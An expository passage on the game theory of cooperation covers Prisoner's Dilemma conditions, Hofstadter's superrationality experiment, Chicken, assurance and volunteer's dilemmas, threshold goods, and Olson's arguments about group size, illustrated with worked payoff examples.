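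Dawes thinks the utilities that matter most for cooperation come from altruism, social norms and conscience. Suppose an altruistic player in the original chip game values each dollar the others receive at 60 cents. Choosing blue costs this player $1 and saves the other two $1 each, which the player values at $1.20 in total. Blue is now the dominant choice, although red still pays the player more money. Dawes adds that altruism can have this effect only if people know how their choices affect others.

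Dawes applies the distinction to Garrett Hardin's pasture. Hardin writes about the herdsman's "utility" but means his economic gain. In Dawes's view, it therefore doesn't follow that a pasture open to all must end in ruin, because herdsmen may care about other things.

The argument for defection is valid only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. Game theorists usually insist on this, so they settle the payoffs when they set up a model and do not add motives while working out what the players will do.

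The economist Ken Binmore treats payoffs as a record of what people would choose, in passages that Lehtinen (2011) quotes and criticises in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. If Adam would defect when he knew that Eve was going to cooperate, the theorist gives him a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating in that case. If he would also defect when he knew that she was going to defect, the theorist gives defecting the higher payoff in that case too. As long as Adam is consistent, he must then defect whatever he expects Eve to do, so on Binmore's view a player who willingly cooperates is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

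Lehtinen agrees that rational players in a single Prisoner's Dilemma would defect, but denies that their choices in the game can define their payoffs. The players never choose among all the possible outcomes. In the chip game, each player picks one chip and cannot choose between three blue chips and three red ones. Evidence about whether condition (2) holds must therefore come from outside the game.

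As Binmore's reply implies, the claim that people in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect is a matter of logic. No amount of cooperation could count against it, because anyone who cooperates is by definition playing some other game. The model can still be tested, because it is an empirical question whether the residents of Eugene, or the players in an experiment, have the preferences it attributes to them. If an experimenter assumes that players care only about their own money, cooperation is evidence against that assumption.

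Whether people choose consistently is also an empirical question. Someone might drive when told that all the other residents are driving, and also when told that they are all cycling, yet cycle when told nothing. Binmore's argument shows that such a person is inconsistent, but it can't rule out that such people exist.

Theorists risk adjusting the payoffs after the event to fit whatever people did. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that a utility function with enough parameters can fit any behaviour. His test is whether the function also predicts what people will do in new situations. He thinks attempts to explain cooperation by adding a concern for others to the utility function have failed this test.

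The same standard should apply to explanations of defection. Driving during an alert does not show that people in Eugene are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who doesn't mind smog, and would rather that everyone drove, would drive too.

### What the players know

Game theorists normally assume that players are rational, know one another's payoffs, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. The argument for defection requires much less, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a player with a dominant choice only needs to know his or her own payoffs. A driver in Eugene can be wrong about how many neighbours will cycle, or why, and driving will still be the better choice.

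Players need to know more if one of them lacks a dominant choice. Suppose the first player in a two-player game has the usual payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, but the second gets only 3 for defecting against a cooperator. The second player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, for 4, but still prefers to defect against a defector. If the second player knows the first player's payoffs and expects the first to act on them, both will defect and get 2 each. If the second player wrongly thinks that the first also prefers to return cooperation, the second may cooperate and get 0.

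Players can misunderstand even their own payoffs. In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a player might forget that the pool is split four ways and expect $2 back for every dollar contributed. This player will contribute everything, and an observer could easily mistake the error for generosity.

### Independent choices

Condition (1) compares a player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting while the others' choices stay the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter challenged this comparison in a *Scientific American* column in June 1983. The column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), reports an experiment he carried out by post with twenty friends.

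Hofstadter asked each of twenty friends to reply with a single letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as that friend's choice in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter told his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, not to consult anyone, and not to expect to share the winnings later.

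If m of the twenty cooperate, the payoffs in dollars are

C(m) = 3(m − 1)

D(m) = 5m + (19 − m) = 19 + 4m.

Everyone gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so condition (2) holds. Condition (1) also holds, because when k of the other nineteen cooperate, defecting pays 19 + 4k dollars and cooperating pays 3k dollars. Defecting therefore pays $19 more if none of them cooperate and $38 more if they all do.

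Fourteen people defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate, and even those who cooperated had not followed the reasoning he had in mind. One cooperated because of a coin toss. Another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, a motive that the dollar payoffs did not include.

Hofstadter's case for cooperating assumes that rational people who face the same problem will reach the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone determines which letter to send, all twenty players will send the same one. Each would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D, so the rational choice must be C. Hofstadter calls people who think this way, and who expect one another to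 do so, "superrational". He says they should cooperate even if the others' replies are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

Sidney Nagel, one of the friends, lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but he saw no justification for it. Nothing he did would affect the others, so he treated their choices as fixed and defected. This is the causal reply to Hofstadter, which holds that even if all twenty people think alike, a player who switches from C to D does not change the others' choices. If the other nineteen chose C, the player gets $95 by defecting and $57 by cooperating.

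A defender of Hofstadter can answer that a choice may be evidence about other people's choices without causing them. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will make the same choice as he or she does with probability q. The player's expected payoffs are

cooperating: 19 × 3q = 57q

defecting: 19 × [q + 5(1 − q)] = 95 − 76q.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. When q is 80 per cent, a player can expect $45.60 from cooperating and $34.20 from defecting. Hofstadter's argument is the extreme case in which q is 100 per cent. This evidential version requires a strong connection between one person's choice and another's, but people don't all have to think exactly alike.

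Scott Buresh, another of the friends, used himself as evidence in this way but still defected. He felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating. Both his guess and his arithmetic were right. Hofstadter objects that Buresh treated his inclinations as typical but not his final decision, which others could have reached by the same steps. Hofstadter accepts that people who believe their decisions are independent of everyone else's should defect.

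Hofstadter's premise that rational people reach the same answer is not enough to show what that answer is. If the causal reply is correct, they will all see that it is and defect. To argue for cooperation, Hofstadter compares a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects, as though a single player could choose between them. He admits that telling the player to take their pick is misleading. An evidential reasoner need not claim that a player has this power, but must hold that it is rational to choose an action because of what it indicates about other people, and not only because of what it causes.

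In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to scold him by asking what would happen if everybody behaved like that. Elsewhere he calls the argument for cooperating in a single round the "Symmetry Fallacy" and attributes it to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport. Most game theorists agree that it is a fallacy, and superrationality has not become a standard part of game theory.

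Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Causal decision theory evaluates actions by their effects and recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory evaluates them by what one should expect on learning that one had taken them, and it recommends cooperating with people who are similar enough to oneself. The two theories also give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which one of Hofstadter's friends mentioned as he defected. The player can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a smaller sum in plain view. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. The causal theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is in the box, while the evidential theory recommends taking only the box.

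The dispute matters less for a town than for Hofstadter's twenty friends, because strangers have less cause to believe that they reason alike. Even the friends did not all reach the same answer, although he had tried to explain the situation to them all in the same way.

Choices can also depend on one another causally. Capraro and Halpern consider "translucent" players, who believe that others might notice if they decided to defect and might respond by defecting too. Suppose that in the public goods game with four players, $10 each and a multiplier of 2, a player plans to contribute and is sure that the other three do too, but considers keeping the money. Keeping it gains the player $5, but the player loses $5 for each of the others who notices the change of mind and withdraws. If the player thinks that each of them has a probability a of noticing, the expected loss is $15a, so contributing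 is better whenever a is greater than one third.

Here a player has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, so even someone who rejects Hofstadter's argument can accept the calculation. The belief about being noticed is the weak point. Capraro and Halpern think that people acquire it from dealing with others face to face and carry it into anonymous experiments, where it arguably does not apply. Their theory could explain why some people cooperate with strangers over a computer, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

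### One round and no enforceable agreement

Finally, the standard argument assumes that the players meet only once. In a single round of the chip game, a red chip is worth $1 more than a blue one. If there are more rounds, the other players may respond to a red chip by choosing red themselves, and each such choice costs the first player $1. The gain from defecting now could then be smaller than the later losses, in which case always choosing red would no longer be dominant.

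The argument also assumes that the players cannot make binding agreements. Suppose the three could sign a contract that fined anyone with a red chip a further $1.50. Choosing red would then leave a player 50 cents worse off than choosing blue, whatever the others did, so all three would choose blue and keep their dollar. The contract solves the problem by changing the payoffs so that condition (1) no longer holds.

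An unenforceable promise does not change the dollar payoffs. A player who expects the others to keep their word still gets $2 by choosing red and $1 by choosing blue, and one who expects them to break it has even less reason to choose blue. The promise can affect the players' choices only if they dislike breaking their word, in which case the dollar amounts were not their full payoffs.

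## Situations that resemble the dilemma but have a different structure

An unenforceable promise doesn't help in the chip game, but it could help if the payoffs were slightly different. Suppose the experimenter paid each player a $2 bonus whenever all three chose blue. A player who trusted the other two to choose blue would then get $3 for a blue chip and $2 for a red one, and would have no reason to break a promise to choose blue. A player who expected at least one red chip from the others would still do better with red. Three red chips are therefore still a deficient equilibrium, but red is no longer the dominant choice, so condition (1) fails and the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

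### When the payoff curves cross

In Schelling's diagrams of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff curve for defecting always lies above the curve for cooperating. In other games the curves cross, and the better choice depends on what the other players do. The table gives the heights of the curves in three five-player games.

| Game | Choice | No others cooperate | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
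|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| | Defect | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| **Chicken** | Cooperate | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| | Defect | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| **Assurance game** | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| | Defect | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the assurance game, each player does better when more of the others cooperate, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Chicken and the assurance game also have the same two rows of payoffs, but the row for cooperating in one is the row for defecting in the other.

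### Many-player Chicken

In the two-player game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants to go straight if the other swerves, but to swerve if the other goes straight. With many players, each does better by cooperating when few of the others cooperate, and by defecting when most of them do. The political theorists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward used games of this kind to model public goods in *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982), and climate treaties may have the same structure.

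With the payoffs in the table, the curves for Chicken cross between one and two other cooperators, so in equilibrium exactly two of the five players cooperate. Each cooperator gets 5 and would get 4 by defecting. The other three players get 8 each and would get 7 by cooperating. This equilibrium is deficient too, because each player would get 11 if all five cooperated.

There are ten possible pairs of cooperators, and every player would rather be one of the three defectors. A player who convinces the others that he or she will never cooperate leaves the work to them, but if all five try this, they may all end up with nothing. Drawing lots would settle who cooperates, and the two players chosen would have no reason to back out afterwards.

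Getting all five to cooperate is harder. Suppose two of the defectors sign a contract to cooperate, which would give them 9 each instead of 8. Each of the original cooperators could now get 12 instead of 9 by defecting, and once one defects, the other does better to defect too. The two who signed are then the only cooperators and get 5 each, less than the 8 they had before. Schelling warns that people who are already cooperating may defect when others join them. An agreement therefore has to bind everyone, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling sees little difference between the two games except that in Chicken somebody cooperates in equilibrium.

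Sometimes the equilibrium is good enough, as in Schelling's example of the tow cable that drivers might carry in case of a breakdown. A stranded car and the car towing it need only one cable between them, so carrying one is worthwhile if few other drivers do, but a waste of money if most do. Drivers who carry a cable hardly depend on anyone else's, so their payoff curve is nearly flat. If people could see how common cables were, they would settle where the curves for carrying and not carrying one cross, and everyone would be as well off as if every car had a cable.

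### Assurance games and stag hunts

If cooperating is better than defecting only when enough of the others cooperate, the game is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The second name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters get 4 each from a stag, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. The stag is better for both but riskier. Hunting it has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join in.

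The five-player assurance game also has two equilibria, universal defection with a payoff of 3 each and universal cooperation with a payoff of 16 each. A player does better by cooperating if at least two others cooperate. Once three players cooperate, none of them wants to switch to defecting, and the other two want to join them.

The economist Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished this problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, an article about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008) restates the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. Sen's "isolation paradox" is an N-person Prisoner's Dilemma. The "assurance problem" differs only in that a player prefers to cooperate if all the others do. The chip game with the bonus is an assurance problem in this strict sense. The five-player game is less strict, since a player prefers to cooperate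 if at least two others do.

Players need a great deal of trust to cooperate in Sen's strict version. In the chip game with the bonus, choosing blue instead of red gains a player $1 if both of the others choose blue and loses $1 if they don't. Blue is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that both choose blue is more than half. If they choose independently, each must be at least 71 per cent likely to choose blue. With a hundred other players and the same stakes, each would have to be more than 99.3 per cent likely to choose it.

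Hammond argues that a utilitarian should want to turn isolation paradoxes into assurance problems. One way is to raise the payoff for universal cooperation, as the bonus does. But in a large population one person barely changes the proportion who cooperate, so defecting may remain dominant unless the payoff jumps when the last person cooperates, and few benefits in a city depend on the last resident in this way.

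Once people reach universal cooperation in an assurance game, nobody has to enforce it. If they are choosing for the first time, Schelling thinks it may be enough for them to talk, so that each expects the others to cooperate. If they have already settled into defecting, they need to organise a switch together, since nobody wants to go first. He draws the major division between games where the better outcome sustains itself and games where somebody must enforce it. He treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "special, but not very special" case of the games that need enforcement.

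It can be hard to tell which kind of game people are in. Schelling begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why ice hockey players did not wear helmets, even after one of them had suffered a serious head injury. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If that is true even when all the other players wear one, playing without a helmet may be a dominant choice, and the league would have to keep enforcing a rule. But one player said that going without a helmet was foolish and that he did it only because the others did. If he would willingly wear one when they did, the players are in an assurance game, and a rule would be needed only to get them started. Players could welcome a compulsory rule in either case, so their support does not show which game they are in.

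The number of players can also determine whether a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose only two people play the assurance game in the table, and the payoffs still depend on how many others cooperate. Two cooperators then get 4 each and two defectors get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a third person joins, a player with two cooperating partners gets 8 by cooperating and 7 by defecting, so universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Schelling concludes that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are assurance games with too few players. However, adding players does not make universal cooperation an equilibrium if the payoffs depend on the proportion who cooperate, or if the payoff curves are parallel.

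### Benefits that arrive at a threshold

The payoff curves can also cross twice. In Schelling's example of a committee meeting, it is not worth going if too few people will be there to form a quorum. Over some middle range, one more person makes enough difference to justify the trip. If plenty of others are going, a member may as well stay away. The two equilibria are no attendance and moderate attendance.

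An election is a clearer case, because a single vote changes the result only when the other votes fall exactly one short. Suppose a proposal has 25 supporters and needs 13 votes to pass. Each supporter values its passing at $100, and voting costs each of them $5 in time and trouble.

| Other supporters who vote | Payoff for voting | Payoff for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | −$5 | $0 |
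| Exactly 12 | $95 | $0 |
| 13 or more | $95 | $100 |

Abstaining is better in every row but one, so it is not dominant. Universal abstention is an equilibrium, because no supporter can gain by voting alone. It is also an equilibrium for exactly 13 to vote, because each of them is decisive and the other twelve have no reason to join them. This is the best outcome for the supporters as a group, since each additional vote would waste $5. But it is hard to reach, because there are 5,200,300 different groups of 13 and every supporter would rather be one of the twelve who stay at home.

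A supporter who doesn't know how many others will vote has to estimate the chance that exactly twelve will. Voting is worthwhile if that chance is more than 5 per cent. If each of the other 24 votes independently with a probability of one half, the chance is about 16 per cent, so a vote is worth $16 and costs $5. If each votes with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent, and a vote is worth about 8 cents.

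If the others vote independently and with the same probability, the chance of being decisive is never higher than this 16 per cent. If the proposal were worth only $25 to each supporter, a vote would be worth at most about $4, and abstaining would be better whatever probability the supporter assigned to the others' voting. The encyclopedia describes the same progression, in which cooperating is better at a single point when voters are fully informed, over a small range of estimates when they are partly informed, and never when they know very little. Even then, condition (1) fails for the actual payoffs, since a supporter who abstained and learned that exactly twelve others had voted would regret abstaining.

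### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed the case where the threshold is one person. Every player receives a benefit b if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount c. A player should volunteer if they expect nobody else to, since they then get b − c instead of nothing, but should abstain and get b if they expect someone else to volunteer. The game is therefore an extreme form of Chicken, with no dominant choice.

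Any outcome with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, but strangers may have no way to agree on who it should be. If they all behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to abstain with some probability q that leaves the others indifferent between volunteering and abstaining. The expected payoffs are

volunteering: b − c

abstaining: b × [1 − q^(N − 1)].

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 players volunteers. Setting the payoffs equal gives q^(N − 1) = c/b, so each player abstains with probability

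q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

Nobody volunteers if all N players abstain, which happens with probability

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

Suppose the benefit is $100 and the cost is $25, so that c/b is one quarter.

| Group size | Chance that a given player abstains | Average number of volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 85.7% | 1.43 | 21.4% |

The larger group is more likely to get no volunteers, even though it has more people who could volunteer. In a group of any size, a player is indifferent between volunteering and abstaining only if there is a 25 per cent chance that all the others abstain. The chance that nobody volunteers is this 25 per cent multiplied by the player's own chance of abstaining. Each player is more likely to abstain in a larger group, so the chance that nobody volunteers rises towards 25 per cent as the group grows. Diekmann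 connects the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the idea that bystanders in an emergency feel less responsible when others are present.

The equilibrium also serves the players poorly. Each can expect $75 whatever the size of the group, the same as by volunteering for certain. If they drew lots to choose a single volunteer, three players would average about $92 each and ten would average $97.50. The player chosen would have no reason to refuse, because then everyone, including that player, would get nothing.

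### Lumpy goods and uncertain thresholds

Taylor and Ward argue that many public goods are "lumpy", meaning that most of the benefit arrives at once when enough people contribute. In their examples of lakes, rivers and fisheries, people can usually exploit the resource up to some critical level without much damage, but beyond that level it loses most of its value. If they are right, many public-goods problems are not Prisoner's Dilemmas, because a person whose contribution would be decisive has a reason to make it.

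A lake shared by 25 households will stay clean only if at least 13 of them keep their waste out of it. A clean lake is worth $100 to each household, and using the landfill instead costs a household $5. If everyone knows the limit, this situation has the same structure as the election. A household that expects exactly 12 others to use the landfill should use it too.

Now suppose that nobody knows the limit, and that the number of households needed is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 25. However many others use the landfill, one more household has a 1 in 25 chance of saving the lake, which is worth $4 to that household and costs it $5. If m households use the landfill, the expected payoffs in dollars are

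C(m) = 4m − 5

D(m) = 4m.

These are parallel lines, as in the linear public goods game. Dumping waste in the lake is dominant in expected payoffs, yet each household can expect $95 if all 25 use the landfill and nothing if none do. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

Uncertainty does not always have this effect. If the households know that the number needed is between 9 and 18, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being decisive when 8 to 17 others use the landfill, and joining them is worthwhile. If a clean lake is worth $200 instead of $100, even a 1 in 25 chance is worth $8, and using the landfill becomes the dominant choice. Taylor and Ward's argument therefore applies best where people know roughly how many are needed or have a lot to lose. According to the encyclopedia, only small, close-knit groups are likely to be well enough informed.

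### Free riders and foul dealers

In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two reasons for defecting, and he returned to the distinction in *Free Riding and Foul Dealing* (1986). Free riders defect because they think their own contribution is very unlikely to be decisive, but they would contribute if they knew that the benefit depended on them. Foul dealers would defect even then, because they can profit at the cooperators' expense.

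Pettit's example is a community of armed and violent people who would all be better off if everyone destroyed their weapons at an agreed time. Someone who knows that all the others will disarm has even more reason to keep a weapon, since nobody else could resist. If that person keeps one, the people who disarmed are worse off than if everyone had stayed armed.

In symbols, a lone defector is a foul dealer if C(N − 1) is less than D(0). In Dawes's ten-player game, the fine triggered by a lone defector leaves the nine cooperators with $8 each, more than the zero they would get if everyone defected, so the defector is only a free rider. A two-player Prisoner's Dilemma always involves foul dealing, because a player who cooperates alone gets S, which is less than P.

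Pettit's two tests, why people defect and how their defection affects others, can give different results. In the linear public goods game with four players, $10 each and a multiplier of 2, a player who is certain that the other three will contribute still gains $5 by keeping the money, which is foul dealing by the first test. But the contributors end up with $15 each, more than the $10 they would have if nobody contributed, so by the second test the defection is only free riding. The second test is easier to apply because it depends only on the payoffs.

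The distinction affects how the cooperators can respond. Pettit argues that threatening to stop cooperating is not credible against a free rider, because the cooperators would give up a benefit that is still worth their contribution. The threat is credible against a foul dealer, since people who have disarmed would be safer if they all rearmed.

Disarmament can be an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling considers people who want to carry a weapon if everybody else does but would rather go unarmed if nobody else does. Reliable weapons checks might be all they need to disarm. In Pettit's community, checks would reveal who had kept a weapon, but people would still have the same reason to keep one.

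### How to identify the game

A game's name does not always indicate its structure. Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, list a many-player "stag hunt" in which people who stay at home get the same share of the catch as the hunters. Suppose there are five people, a hunt needs at least three of them to succeed, hunting costs each hunter $4, and each hunter in a successful hunt adds $2 to everybody's share. As in the election, it is an equilibrium for nobody to hunt or for exactly three to hunt. It is not an equilibrium for all five to hunt, because any of them would save $4 and lose only $2 by staying at home.

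It is safer to ask about the payoffs directly, using expected payoffs if the players are uncertain about the others or about a threshold.

1. Does everyone prefer universal cooperation to universal defection? If not, condition (2) fails and the situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. What is a player's better choice if nobody else cooperates, and what is it if everybody else does? If the answers are to cooperate and then to defect, the game is Chicken. If they are to defect and then to cooperate, it is an assurance game.
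3. If defecting is better in both cases, is there any number of other cooperators in between at which cooperating is better? If there is, the game has a threshold, like the election. If there isn't, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
4. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, does a lone defector leave the cooperators worse off than universal defection would? If so, the defector is a foul dealer, and otherwise a free rider.

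## Group size, negligible contributions and the smallest coalition that gains

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas are much harder to overcome than others. Olson thought the number of players was a main reason, and he gave three arguments for expecting larger groups to do worse.

Olson gives three reasons why larger groups are less likely to provide themselves with enough of a collective good. First, each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit from his or her own contribution, so members stop contributing further short of the amount that would be best for the group. Second, a few members of a large group have too small a combined share of the benefit to pay for even a little of the good themselves. In a smaller group they might manage it by bargaining and watching one another, as firms do in a market with few sellers. Third, organising costs more when there are more people to find, consult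 and persuade, and the group has to meet this cost before it gets any of the good, though Olson accepts that the cost per member need not rise.

He applies the argument about shares to firms that could raise their industry's price by producing less. Suppose production costs nothing and there are four equal firms. A firm that cuts the industry's output by 1 per cent gives up 4 per cent of its own sales, so it gains only if the price rises by more than 4 per cent. With a thousand equal firms, one that cuts the industry's output by 0.01 per cent gives up 10 per cent of its own sales. The price would then have to rise by more than 10 per cent, which is unlikely after so small a cut.

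The game of fines shows the same effect. The advantage of defecting is the gain d minus one share of the fine:

d − (d + L)/N.

If d and L stay fixed, this advantage grows with N. In Dawes's example d is $100 and L is $20.

| Players | Defector's share of the fine | Advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| 10 | $12.00 | $88.00 |
| 100 | $1.20 | $98.80 |
| 1,000 | $0.12 | $99.88 |

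Most of the increase occurs while the group is still small. The advantage can never exceed $100, so a group of a thousand is barely worse off in this respect than a group of a hundred. In small groups, size can determine whether there is a dilemma at all, because d must exceed L/(N − 1). If d is only $3 and L is still $20, a dilemma requires at least eight players.

### What stays the same as the group grows

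These calculations assume that each defection does a fixed total amount of harm, which the players share. If each defection instead costs every player $12, a player gains $88 by defecting, whatever the group's size. But the group's net loss from each defection rises from $20 with ten players to $1,100 with a hundred, so larger groups have much more to gain from cooperation.

Russell Hardin and Michael Taylor argued in reply to Olson that the effect of group size depends on what one holds constant as the group grows, and on whether its members have to divide the good among themselves. A bridge or a radio broadcast can serve extra people at little or no extra cost, a property economists call jointness of supply.

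The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that Olson's conclusion holds only for goods with little jointness. To simplify one of their examples, suppose that a university department needs one computer terminal per member, and that anyone may use any terminal. A professor who buys one for $500 provides a tenth of what a department of ten needs, but only a hundredth of what a department of a hundred needs. The purchase is worthwhile only if the professor values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one.

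They contrast this with a connection to an international computer network, which costs the same however many people use it. Suppose that one person in a hundred has enough interest and research money to pay the whole fee. The chance that a department includes at least one such person is about 10 per cent with ten members, 63 per cent with a hundred and almost 100 per cent with a thousand. A larger group is therefore more likely to be privileged, in Olson's sense of having a member who would gain by paying alone.

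Olson acknowledges in a footnote that if one member finds a good worth buying alone, and millions of people then join the group without raising its cost, that member still has the same reason to buy it. He calls the case trivial in practice, because he thinks the goods large groups want usually cost far more than they are worth to any one member. He adds that the group would still get much too little. The ideal amount rises with every person who benefits, while the buyer has no reason to buy more. Olson is right, but this shows only that a larger group falls further short of the ideal amount, not that it gets less than a smaller group.

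Oliver and Marwell also cite studies in which larger groups were more active. In American cities in the 1960s, the size of the Black population was the best predictor of riots, and on university campuses the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations. These findings are evidence against the claim that large groups do nothing, but they are weaker evidence about how individual members behave, because a campus with ten times as many students is more likely to have a demonstration even if each student is somewhat less likely to join one.

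Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1970), in *I Get By With a Little Help From My Friends*, considered goods that all citizens would share, such as an end to the war in Vietnam. They treated contributing as a decision made under uncertainty about what others will do. In their account, group size matters only if it changes what a person can expect a contribution to achieve. For example, adding people who are certain not to vote does not change the chance that one vote will decide an election.

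The cost of effort can also favour large groups. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) find that larger groups are more effective at lobbying for a prize, even when the winners have to divide it, if each person's cost rises at least as fast as the square of their effort. If the cost equals the square of the effort, ten people who each supply ten units bear a cost of 100 each, or 1,000 in total. A hundred people can supply the same amount at one unit each, for a total cost of 100.

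### When one contribution seems to make no difference

Olson's account of large groups also relies on the idea that nobody would notice a single contribution. In an "intermediate" group, no member would gain by paying for the good alone, but the others notice if someone stops paying and may stop too. Each member therefore has some reason to continue, and Olson considers the outcome indeterminate. In a "latent" group, nobody notices if a member stops paying, so nobody reacts. He points out that whether members notice depends partly on information, since a group can publicise who has paid.

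Whether others notice a contribution can matter when they can respond to it, but it doesn't affect the payoffs in a single round. In the public goods game with four players and $10 each, everybody notices the $5 they receive from a contribution, yet keeping the money is still dominant. But a contribution of one cent that returned two cents to the contributor would be worth making even if nobody noticed it.

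The political theorist Richard Tuck criticised Olson for conflating these ideas, and Brennan (2015), in *Olson and imperceptible differences*, finds the criticism plausible. The incentive to free ride depends on how a contribution's benefit to the contributor compares with its cost, not on whether its effect is negligible. Brennan adds that people can often see whether someone has contributed even when they cannot see what the contribution achieved. For example, neighbours may know who voted and think better of them for it. Their esteem is a private reward that does not depend on the vote's effect on the result.

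The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contributions that add substantially to a public good but return almost nothing to the people who make them. Suppose 10,000 people play the public goods game with $10 each and a multiplier of 2. A $10 contribution adds $20 to the pool, and each person's share of that is a fifth of a cent. The contributor loses almost $10, while the others together gain almost $20.

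If no contribution had any effect, there would be no dilemma, because the contributions would add up to nothing and universal cooperation would leave everyone worse off by the cost of contributing. In the parallel-lines notation, b would be zero, which violates b < d < Nb. In a dilemma, most contributions can have no effect only if a few have a large one, as happens when a benefit arrives only once contributions reach a threshold.

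The difference between a small effect and none matters most for people who care about others. A selfless farmer deciding whether to restrict output to raise farm prices should add up the gains to all the other farmers, and the sum may be large even if each gain is tiny. Olson, by contrast, thought that even a selfless farmer would have no reason to restrict output, since no other farmer would notice the benefit. *Why Not Eat an Eclair?*, in the London Review of Books, similarly claims that selfless motives do not make a contribution to a large group any more useful.

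Derek Parfit defended this way of counting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a large number of wounded, thirsty men in a desert and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water. The people with water can pour their pints into a cart, which will take it to the men to be shared equally. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, too little for him to notice. Parfit concluded that people can have a moral reason to act because of what they and others do together, even if nobody would perceive the effects of each person's act.

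Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that a perceptible harm can be made up entirely of imperceptible ones. If a thousand small increases in an electric current take a person from comfort to agony, and the person reports how it feels after each one, at least one report must differ from the one before. Kagan therefore argued that in such cases each act has a small chance of triggering a large effect. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales, a customer who doesn't know how many have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so each purchase adds one chicken to the orders on average. Julia Nefsky replied that a series of steps can lead from comfort to agony without any one step making a definite difference, just as no particular grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap.

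When the lake's threshold is unknown, whether a household should use the landfill depends on whose benefits it counts. Using the landfill costs the household $5 and gives it a 1 in 25 chance of saving the lake. That chance is worth less than $5 to the household but $100 to all 25 households together. A selfish household should therefore use the lake, while one that cares equally about its neighbours should use the landfill. If the household knew that the lake was already safe or beyond saving, its chance of making a difference would be zero.

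Tuck also argued that some votes help bring about a result even when others would have been enough. *Tuck on the Rationality of Voting* replies that this does not show that voting is rational, except in unusual cases. Suppose 20 of the 25 supporters in the earlier election vote, when 13 would have been enough. One of them may truthfully say that he or she helped pass the proposal. But it would have passed anyway, so someone who cared only about the result would have done better to save the $5.

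### How k depends on the number of players

For the members of a group to gain by cooperating, it is enough for k of them to take part, where k is Schelling's minimum number of cooperators who do better than under universal defection. When the payoff lines are parallel, each cooperator gives up d and receives b from every cooperator, including himself or herself. So

C(m) − D(0) = mb − d,

and the cooperators gain if m is greater than d/b. In Dawes's ten-player game, d/b is 100/12, or about 8.3, so k is 9.

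If the same $120 fine were divided among a hundred players, b would be $1.20 and k would be 84. But if each defection still cost every player $12, nine cooperators would be enough in a group of any size. Whether k rises with N therefore depends, as the size argument does, on whether the players share a fixed harm or each suffer the full effect.

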